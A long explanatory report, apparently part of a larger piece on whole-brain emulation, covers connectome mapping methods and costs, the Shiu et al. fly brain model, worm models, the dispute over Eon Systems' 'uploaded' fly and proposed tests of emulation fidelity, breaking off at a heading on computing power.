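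Expansion microscopy makes small structures visible by enlarging the tissue. Researchers form a gel throughout a piece of brain, loosen the tissue's own structure and add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue in every direction. After a 16-fold expansion, a fibre 50 nanometres wide measures 800 nanometres, which is large enough for an ordinary light microscope to resolve.

In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues published LICONN, a version of expansion microscopy for tracing all the neurons in a sample. They stained proteins throughout the tissue and expanded the tissue in several rounds. In samples of mouse brain, LICONN could distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. After proofreading, the tracing was about as accurate as tracing from electron microscope images.

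LICONN also records some of the brain's chemistry. Researchers can attach glowing antibodies to particular proteins to show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. The same labelling reveals gap junctions, tiny channels that join cells directly and are hard to find with an electron microscope. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict the locations of certain proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, which could reduce the number of stains a large brain would need.

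The method is slow so far. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, at about 17 million voxels a second. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to the inexpensive microscope rather than the way the tissue was prepared, so faster optics should help. Researchers also do not yet know how to keep a whole human brain from distorting as it is enlarged, and nobody has expanded anything close to that size.

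### Barcodes and PATHFINDER

Faster imaging makes little difference if people cannot correct the tracing. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading their fly wiring map took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron if a person works 2,000 hours a year. At the same rate, proofreading a human brain map would take 23 million person-years, and mammalian neurons are harder to proofread. Correcting just the nearby branches of the output fibre of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

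E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to avoid much of this work with protein barcodes. Viruses carry the genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Researchers then add coloured antibodies to see which markers each piece of a neuron contains. If a damaged slice interrupts a fibre, they can match the pieces on either side by their markers.

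Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give 2²⁵ or about 34 million possible barcodes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so some must share a barcode, but this causes confusion mainly when two neurons with the same barcode are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this would affect about 10 million human neurons, roughly one in 8,000, and their positions would help tell many of them apart.

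Getting the barcodes into every neuron is harder. An improved virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the barcodes must also spread evenly to the far ends of each fibre. Only living neurons can make the barcode proteins, so barcoding a human brain would mean infecting it while the person was still alive.

Google's PATHFINDER uses software for proofreading instead. It assembles many possible neurons from the traced fragments, and a second model uses a larger region to check whether each one has a plausible shape. In a 2025 preprint, its developers reported that it sped up proofreading 84-fold. They tested it on high-quality images, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary ones. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that training the system on artificial as well as real neurons has since made it faster and more accurate, but they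 say a fruit fly still takes years of human effort.

### What researchers have mapped

The table shows the largest or most complete synapse-level maps. Counts of proofread neurons in the mouse and human samples date from September 2025.

| Tissue | Neurons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | About ten maps, the first from 1986 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | Finished in 2024 |
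| Female fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | Finished in June 2026 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Finished in September 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | about 100,000 | Imaged and traced, proofreading under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | Traced, about 2% of neurons fully proofread |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | Traced, about 100 neurons fully proofread |

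The FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton University, made the 2024 map. Its leaders also worked on the June 2026 map of a female fly, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. That map adds the nerve cord, which is the fly's version of a spinal cord and controls the legs and wings. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the proofreaders included professional teams and volunteers from the public.

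The count of 166,700 neurons in the male fly comes from MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Reported totals for its connections range from 125 million to over 300 million because they count different things. Berg and colleagues found 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but proofreaders had attached both sides of the synapse to a known neuron in only 40.1% of cases. That leaves 125 million connections, the number Januszewski and Jain give. Most of the others lead to fragments that had too few synapses to be proofread. The software that finds synapses also makes mistakes. In tests, about 82% of the synapses it reported were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones.

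A finished map therefore shows nearly every neuron but not every connection, though it is still reliable enough to compare with other flies. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of their neurons to a cell type in earlier maps, and revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. In an earlier comparison between two female brains, researchers revised over 44% of cell types. The map is strong evidence about which types of neuron connect, but weaker evidence about exactly how many synapses join two particular cells.

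Synapse detection in mammals can be more accurate. For one sample of cortex, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* cites tests in which software found 89% of the real synapses, and 96% of the synapses it reported were real. Inhibitory synapses are harder to detect, which could be a serious problem for an emulation because a circuit with too little inhibition can become overactive.

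The bigger problem in mammals is that the tracing is unfinished. By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections to the tracing of the mouse sample, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Many of these corrections were made for particular studies, so some neurons are traced much more completely than others. The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, has received even less proofreading. Expert reviewers needed over 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron.

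No complete map of a mouse brain exists. The largest current efforts aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain said the new methods would help with mapping "a portion of the mouse brain". The fly researchers plan to map the zebrafish larva and adult *Danionella*, another small fish, next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

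### What a mouse or human map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, including imaging and proofreading. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Even at the lower price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain vary enormously. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, cites these figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He now sees a way to map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER.

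The table converts each estimate into a price per neuron and applies it to both brains.

| Basis | Per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm map | $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| Wellcome estimate, proofreading only | $100–300 | $7–21 billion | $8.6–26 trillion |
| Recent zebrafish work | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Schons's projection | $1.40 | $100 million | $120 billion |

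These human totals are rough because the cost depends on brain volume as well as the number of neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,700 times the volume. Scaling Schons's projection by volume would give around $270 billion.

His mouse figure is more plausible than it looks. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, so a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours. If these are all proofreaders' hours, paid at $10 each, a rate that Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced work, the labour would cost $67 million. Without the 84-fold improvement, it would cost $5.6 billion, which is close to Wellcome's lower figure. PATHFINDER could therefore account for most of the gap between the two estimates.

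But that would leave only $33 million for everything else, far less than Wellcome allowed for imaging alone. Researchers have also not yet made expansion, barcodes and automatic proofreading work together on a whole brain of any mammal, so the $100 million is best read as a target. The older estimate is uncertain too, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same Wellcome study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion".

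### How long it would take to scan a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 of the best electron microscopes four years, or 80 microscope-years. A rough estimate from 2026, which its author worked out partly with an AI model, multiplies this by 2,400 to account for the size of a human brain, giving about 190,000 microscope-years. An earlier estimate for a human brain was 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

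The same author estimates that LICONN would need about 900,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain with its present microscope, but only 16,000 if the optics were 56 times as fast. Light microscopes of that speed already exist, but their images aren't sharp enough to trace every neuron. If engineers solve that problem, 16,000 microscopes, costing about $4 billion at present prices, could scan a human brain in a year. Each additional round of staining, to record more proteins, would add about as much scanning time again. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, because it assumes that a method tested on tiny tissue samples will work as well on a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

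Storage would be less of an obstacle. With 10-nanometre voxels stored at two bytes each, the images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes). The world's total digital storage was an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. But existing software can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, an amount that a group of very large data centres could hold.

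X-ray imaging could be much quicker if less detail were enough. SYNAPSE, a mainly Asian collaboration of X-ray laboratories, has imaged brain tissue at a cubic millimetre a minute, so one laboratory could image a human brain in a little over two years. Its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so the images will show where cells are and where the long fibres run, but not individual synapses.

### What a wiring map leaves out

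A connectome shows that one neuron can influence another, but not how much or in what way. The strength of a synapse depends partly on how much chemical the sending cell releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has. Large synapses tend to be stronger than small ones, so images can help researchers estimate a synapse's strength but not measure it directly.

The type of receptor matters as well. Glutamate, one of the chemicals that cross synapses, usually excites neurons in the human brain but often inhibits them in a fly, because the receiving cells have different receptors. Software can predict from electron microscope images which chemical a neuron releases, and Berg and colleagues included such predictions in their map. But different receptors can look alike in these images, so builders have to infer the chemical's effect from other experiments. Expansion microscopy can label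 receptors directly, but only those researchers have chosen to look for.

Neuromodulators such as serotonin are even harder to map, because they can drift through the tissue and affect cells that have no synapse with the cells that released them. There are hundreds of these signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction. A scan might show where a neuromodulator was at the moment of death, but not when the brain would have released it.

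A map also doesn't show activity. To see how neurons respond, researchers make them glow when active and film them in a living animal. They have recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain at once and about half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. In mice, they have recorded about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain. A single scan also cannot show plasticity, because it records synapses at only one moment.

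Other measurements can fill in some of what is missing. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns. Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same zebrafish larva. Such paired data are very rare, and researchers can use them to test whether wiring predicts activity.

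### Why a detailed scan destroys the brain

The chemicals that preserve a brain for mapping also kill it. Researchers then slice the tissue or mill it away with ion beams, and expansion loosens it and swells it to many times its original size. X-rays can image thicker pieces without cutting, but seeing synapses would require radiation doses that damage the tissue.

Non-invasive scanners are far too coarse to map a brain's wiring and chemistry. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes cannot image deep into a living brain at the necessary resolution.

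A destructive scan can be done only once per brain, so researchers cannot go back to the living brain if they later find that they needed a protein they had not stained, or that a slice from an important region is missing. They would therefore need to practise on animals, and probably build a working emulation of one, before they could know what to record in a human brain.

This rules out scanning a person who expects to go on living, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because a species-generic emulation could start from the brain of a donor who had just died. Researchers could also take the properties of each cell type from several donors, much as the worm's first map combined several animals. Combining the wiring would be harder, because human brains are unlikely to match neuron by neuron as worms' do.

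### Measurement as the limit on accuracy

In a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement limits the accuracy of brain models more than computing power does. They suggest judging a brain model by how much biological information constrains it rather than by how many neurons it contains. The Brighter Side of News summarises the review in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

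Existing models support this argument. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, but they had to estimate its connections from MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses. A faster computer would have sped up the simulation without making those estimates more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on digital twins, models that represent one living person and track changes in that person's brain. They expect such models to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and connections elsewhere, and MRI scans of the individual. AGI does not require tracking a brain over time, so a single destructive scan avoids part of the difficulty. However, builders would still need to know how the scanned neurons behaved when alive.

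Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Many of the methods that work in animals require genetic engineering or drastic surgery, and implants in people sample at most a few thousand neurons. They propose learning from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to a scanned mammalian brain. No one knows whether rules from a fish would hold for the human cortex. Researchers can partly test this in mice, because they can both scan a mouse's brain and record from a large sample of its neurons.

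## Turning a wiring map into a working model

A connectome is a static map. To turn it into a working model, researchers must add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the map contains only part of the information needed to write that rule. Researchers have built a model of a whole fruit fly brain using one of the simplest rules available, and it correctly predicted parts of the fly's feeding and grooming reflexes. Models of the worm C. elegans still reproduce only some of its behaviour, although its nervous system is much smaller and its wiring has been public since 1986.

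### The leaky integrate-and-fire equation

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage and inhibitory synapses lower it. Charge leaks through the membrane, so without input the voltage drifts back to its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the voltage resets. A leaky integrate-and-fire model includes very little beyond these features, which makes it a kind of point neuron.

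Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in the fly brain the same equations. For neuron *i*, they are:

*dvᵢ/dt = [gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)] / T*

*dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ*

The first equation gives the rate at which the voltage changes, and the second the rate at which input fades. When another neuron, *j*, spikes, *gᵢ* jumps by *wⱼᵢ* after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds (ms):

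*wⱼᵢ = ± nⱼᵢ × W*

The sign is plus if neuron *j* is excitatory and minus if it is inhibitory.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *vᵢ* | Voltage of neuron *i* | Changes over time |
| *gᵢ* | Input from recently active synapses | Changes over time, starting at 0 |
| *V_rest* | Voltage at rest and just after a spike | −52 millivolts (mV) |
| *V_threshold* | Voltage at which the neuron spikes | −45 mV |
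| *T* | Time over which the voltage drifts back to rest | 20 ms |
| *τ* | Time over which input fades | 5 ms |
| *nⱼᵢ* | Number of synapses from *j* to *i* | From the connectome |
| *W* | Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV |

To make a resting neuron fire, its inputs must raise the voltage by 7 mV. If each synapse raised it directly by 0.275 mV, 26 synapses would be enough, because 7 / 0.275 is about 25.5. But in the equations a synapse adds 0.275 mV to *gᵢ*, which fades before the voltage can catch up with it. If a resting neuron receives a total input of *g₀* at one instant, its voltage after a time *t* is

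*v − V_rest = g₀ × τ/(T − τ) × (e^(−t/T) − e^(−t/τ))*

The voltage rise peaks after about 9 ms, at 0.157 × *g₀*. Reaching the 7 mV needed to fire therefore takes a *g₀* of about 44.4 mV, or 162 excitatory synapses active at the same moment. Few pairs of fly neurons share that many synapses, so a neuron in the model usually fires only when several others fire together or one fires repeatedly.

### One free number for a whole brain

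Shiu and colleagues applied these equations to 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire connectome. They took the electrical values from earlier studies of flies and used software predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They set the one remaining value, *W*, so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80% of its highest firing rate.

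MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the feeding tube that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar. In the model, activating the sugar neurons on one side made MN9 fire more strongly on the other side, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. Shiu and colleagues then shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real strengths but in only one of 100 with shuffled ones, so this response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

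### The taste and grooming experiments

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of the brain. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which they could switch on one type at a time with light, recorded whether the proboscis extended, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
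| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model predicted the result correctly for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types don't make the proboscis extend, so a program that always predicted "no extension" would have been correct for 87%. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 predictions of extension were correct.

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding, which was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that they attracted flies to mild salt. In the model, these neurons were not strong enough to stop the response to strong sugar, but bitter-sensing neurons were. Flies behaved as predicted in both cases when the researchers activated the neurons with light.

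For grooming, Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch-sensing neurons from the antennae in the model, which identified the main neurons that other researchers had linked to antennal cleaning. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to one of those cells, aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons may explain the difference, since silencing them in the model let the second group activate aBN1 too.

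### What the 91% figure counted

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions were for the 106 neuron types in the feeding test, and without them the accuracy is 84%. The predictions were mostly about whether a type of neuron responds to a taste, or whether switching it on or off changes a reflex. They did not cover how a fly walks or how its neurons' activity changes over time, and Shiu and colleagues say the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right.

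The choice of *W* made little difference to accuracy, which was still 85% with *W* reduced by 30% and 88% with it raised by 30%. The signs of the connections mattered more. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the feeding test rose from 1% to 16%.

This is strong evidence that wiring and signs determine a good deal about a fly's short reflexes. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on memory, hunger or the fly's recent past, because the model includes none of these.

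### What the wiring does not supply

Two of the model's mistakes point to features it lacks. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, so it probably works by stopping that cell from inhibiting others. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the second cell has no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also failed on a type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that cells need to process certain signalling chemicals, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea works through neuromodulation.

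Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map also omits the delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. One way to fill such gaps is to train the model. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) fixed the wiring among 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and adjusted 734 unknown numbers until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then responded much as real ones do. This method requires knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier for motion vision than for most of the human cortex.

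Training cannot supply a mechanism that the model leaves out. A ganglion of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and neuromodulators can switch it between different rhythms without changing its wiring. Most brain models also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Glia supply neurons with energy and clear away used signalling chemicals, but they can also affect behaviour directly. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual world where swimming did not move them forward. Glial cells became more active with each failed attempt, and this activity made the fish stop trying to swim.

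### Fixed synapses and new memories

For AGI, the most serious omission is plasticity. The synapses in Shiu and colleagues' model never change, so nothing that happens to it has a lasting effect. Such a model could hold information for a while in continuing activity, as people do when they repeat a phone number to themselves, but it would lose the information when the activity stopped.

An emulation of a human brain with fixed synapses would learn less than Henry Molaison, the American patient who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. Molaison could hold a conversation but could not remember it later. He could still learn new movements with practice, which the emulation could not. Without plasticity, the emulation would therefore lack one of the brain's main advantages over systems like GPT-5.

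Researchers understand some forms of plasticity fairly well. When a fly smells an odour and receives an electric shock, neurons that respond to the odour are active at the same time as neurons that release dopamine. The synapses from the odour neurons to certain output neurons then weaken, and the fly avoids the odour. A simple version of the rule is

*Δw = −η × x × d*

Here *Δw* is the change in a synapse's strength, *x* is the activity of the odour neuron, *d* is the amount of dopamine, and *η* sets the speed of learning. If either *x* or *d* is zero, the synapse's strength stays the same.

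A model of a whole brain needs many rules for how connections change. At some synapses in mammals, the order of two spikes a few milliseconds apart determines whether the connection gets stronger or weaker, and at others the same order has the opposite effect. Brains also grow new synapses and remove old ones over days or years.

Errors in the rules would also accumulate. If a model made a synapse 1% too strong each day and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be almost 38 times too strong after a year. Real neurons have ways of keeping their overall activity stable, and an emulation would have to reproduce these.

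### Four decades with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* was the first animal to have its nervous system mapped, but the wiring map has not been enough to emulate it. OpenWorm, an international project run largely by volunteers, began work on a virtual worm in 2011. It has built models of the worm's neurons, muscles and surrounding fluid. In its best-known simulations, the body crawls or swims, but programmers supplied the waves of muscle signals that make it move.

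BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues published in 2024, connects brain, body and environment more closely. Its 136 model neurons have branching shapes and receive signals from a simulated environment, and their activity drives the muscles of a soft virtual body. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The researchers adjusted the connections between neurons until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and fitted the link from neurons to muscles separately. The model does not reproduce other things real worms do, such as sleeping, mating, laying eggs and learning to avoid bacteria that have made them ill.

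The worm is harder to model than its size suggests. Few of its neurons spike, so the equations that worked for the fly do not suit it. The cells are tiny and hard to record from electrically, and researchers have good measurements for only a small share of them. In 2023 Francesca Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

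The slow progress on emulating the worm shows that a complete wiring diagram is not sufficient, but it does not show that emulation is impossible, because few people have worked on it. Some supporters of emulation argue that emulations of larger brains may tolerate more error, because the neurons are more interchangeable than those in a small nervous system, where each has a specialised role. The fly results fit this idea, but Shiu and colleagues tested only a few reflexes, which is much easier than reproducing a worm's whole life.

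### Eon's "uploaded" fruit fly

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, attracted millions of views in March 2026 with a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is Eon's head of engineering.

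Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the company had combined existing components. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, with input from Lappalainen's visual model. The body was NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint model that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. Every 15 ms, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons, the brain model calculated its response, and software converted the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body.

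| Behaviour | What activates the brain model | Output neurons that Eon reads |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards food | Taste signals from the legs and proboscis | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for steering |
| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust on touch neurons | Antennal descending neurons |
| Eating | Contact with sugar | MN9 |

Controllers in the body, rather than the brain model, moved the legs. They had learned to imitate real flies and turned a command such as "walk forward" into joint movements. In a living fly, much of this happens in the nerve cord, which the FlyWire brain map does not include. Eon compares the output neurons to a steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Eon called activity in the visual system "decorative"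 because it had little influence on what the fly did.

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy". In The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, a fly neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, complained that Eon had not explained the figure. The 2024 study reported the same percentage. If Andregg's figure comes from there, it is the accuracy of 164 predictions by a brain model without a body, not of the virtual fly's behavior. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the accuracy as 95%, which is the result of the test on 106 cell types.

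### Objections to the upload claim

In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston asks how the brain model could control a body without anything like a spinal cord. He argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. The model may still have been doing something fly-like internally, but the video could not show it. He also objects that if any model based partly on real wiring counts as a "partial upload", Shiu and colleagues already made one in 2024.

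Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He accused the company of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who would eventually earn it. He thinks the main thing still missing is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which could take decades to compile.

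The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that already knows how to walk can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. An emulation should therefore be judged on whether its internal activity matches a living fly's, rather than on whether it reaches the food.

An experiment soon supported this objection. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Realistic walking is therefore not evidence that the brain model is of a fly, or even of an animal with legs.

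Andregg stood by his claim but said there were different levels of uploading. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was not "a full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name. That name is fair, whereas "upload" wrongly implies a copy of a particular animal, including whatever it had learned. Eon had itself warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released the code for the brain model but initially not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not check the new part.

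### Flies playing video games

Within days of the release of the male fly's wiring map in September 2026, programmers had connected simulations of it to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes versions for Doom, Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Minecraft. Gizmodo (2026) reports that the character in the Mario video jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Mineault, a neuroscientist, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The programmer of the Beat Saber version said that it had been trained too heavily on one song and could not play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Some projects trained a flexible program to convert the fly's neural activity into moves, and that program could produce most of the behaviour by itself. Others adjusted the connections in the fly's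 network, as developers do when they train an ordinary neural network. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in such cases.

The Doom project tried to give its model plasticity. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's light-sensing neurons, and the resulting activity controls the player. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that when the player is hurt, two dopamine neurons fire and change the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the brain where flies store learned associations. An earlier version failed a test of simple conditioning. The programmer, Alex Wormuth, said in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly had killed an enemy, but he did not think it had learned that killing enemies was how to win.

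Leong thinks the games show that a mapped brain can process arbitrary input and make useful decisions. Mineault's analysis suggests otherwise, because the programmers' additions could explain most of the successes. Mineault still welcomes the public interest. He thinks the nerve cord in the new map could make a big difference to serious simulations, because a model that includes it could control a body through the fly's own motor neurons.

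### Models fitted to recorded activity

Researchers can also train a network to predict recordings of a working brain, instead of starting from its wiring. The best-known example is a 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex by Eric Wang and colleagues. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice watched films, including *Mad Max*, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

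The model has a shared network that converts the film, together with the mouse's eye and body movements, into a list of numbers, *h(t)*. The predicted activity of neuron *i* then depends on a weighted sum of that list:

*rᵢ(t) = f(aᵢ · h(t))*

Here *aᵢ* is a set of weights for that neuron and *f* is a fixed function that keeps the result positive. Once the shared network has learned from several mice, adapting the model to a new mouse requires fitting only a small part of it. The student newspaper The Ticker reports that four minutes of recordings are enough.

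The researchers also applied the model to the mouse whose visual cortex the MICrONS project had mapped. The model predicted the type and location of thousands of neurons, as well as connections between them, and Stanford Medicine (2025) says the researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images. According to The Debrief, the model had never been trained on anatomical data. A neuron's response to films therefore gives some information about its type and likely partners, which could help builders fill gaps in a wiring map.

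The mouse model is still closer to a simulation than to an emulation. Its shared network does not copy the circuits between the eye and the cortex, and its neurons do not send signals to one another. Deleting one would leave the predictions for the others unchanged, whereas silencing a real neuron can alter its neighbours' activity. Shiu and colleagues' model predicts activity much less exactly, but it can predict the effect of silencing a cell. The mouse model also covers only visual responses, so it cannot select the mouse's next action.

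Researchers are now applying the approach to people. Meta has trained a model called TRIBE v2 on brain scans of more than 700 volunteers to predict how a brain responds to images, sound and language. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a larger effort. The university plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

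The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another kind of mental activity. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The researchers will record participants' brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and, separately, with magnetic sensors, which track its timing more precisely than MRI.

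Neither instrument can record individual neurons across the brain. Many different circuits could produce the same scan, so a model could predict a person's brain scans without reproducing the mechanisms that let the person think. The model may still be useful for studying brain disorders, which is one of Stanford's aims. Even if it turned out to be a step towards AGI, it would be learning from records of brain activity, much as language models learn from text.

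### What a convincing test would include

Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a model emulates a brain. Judging by the arguments over Eon's fly, such a test would need to combine four kinds of evidence, because a model can produce any one of them for the wrong reasons.

| Test | What researchers would compare | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out activity | Neurons in the model and the animal, using recordings the builders had set aside | Mouse visual cortex model |
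| Disturbance | The effects of silencing or stimulating the same neurons | Shiu and colleagues' taste and grooming predictions |
| Learning | Changes in activity and behaviour after the same experience | No convincing result for a whole brain |
| Behaviour in a body | Movements that the nervous system itself produces | BAAIWorm's zigzag towards food |

Tests on held-out activity should include situations unlike those in the training data. They should also judge a model's score against a realistic maximum, since a neuron never responds exactly the same way twice. If two recordings of the same neuron during the same film had a correlation of 0.6, a model that reached 0.55 would be doing well. Researchers modelling a fly could also check whether the model reproduces the internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns.

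Disturbances are a better test of mechanism, because there is no reason to expect a model that has only learned typical patterns of activity to predict the effects of removing a cell. The builders should make their predictions before the experiment and report how often a simple guess would have been correct. Drugs and hunger would also be good tests, since they change how circuits respond without altering the wiring map.

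To test a brain model by its behaviour, researchers should either use a body without built-in walking controllers or compare the model with shuffled wiring and another animal's connectome attached to the same body. If these substitutes do equally well, the behaviour is not evidence for the brain model. The environment also needs to offer choices, such as whether to approach food next to a threat.

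To test learning, researchers could pair an odour with a shock for both the model and living flies, then check whether the model and the flies learn to avoid the odour at the same rate, forget the association over a similar time, and change at the same synapses. Showing that a model copies an individual fly requires a stronger test, in which researchers could train one fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain, and check whether a model built from the scan avoids that odour without training.

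## The computing power a human brain model needs

Even with a complete map of a human brain and the right rule for how every neuron and synapse behaves, researchers would need a computer that could run the model. Supercomputers can already simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but only with simplified neurons and guessed wiring.

### Counting the operations

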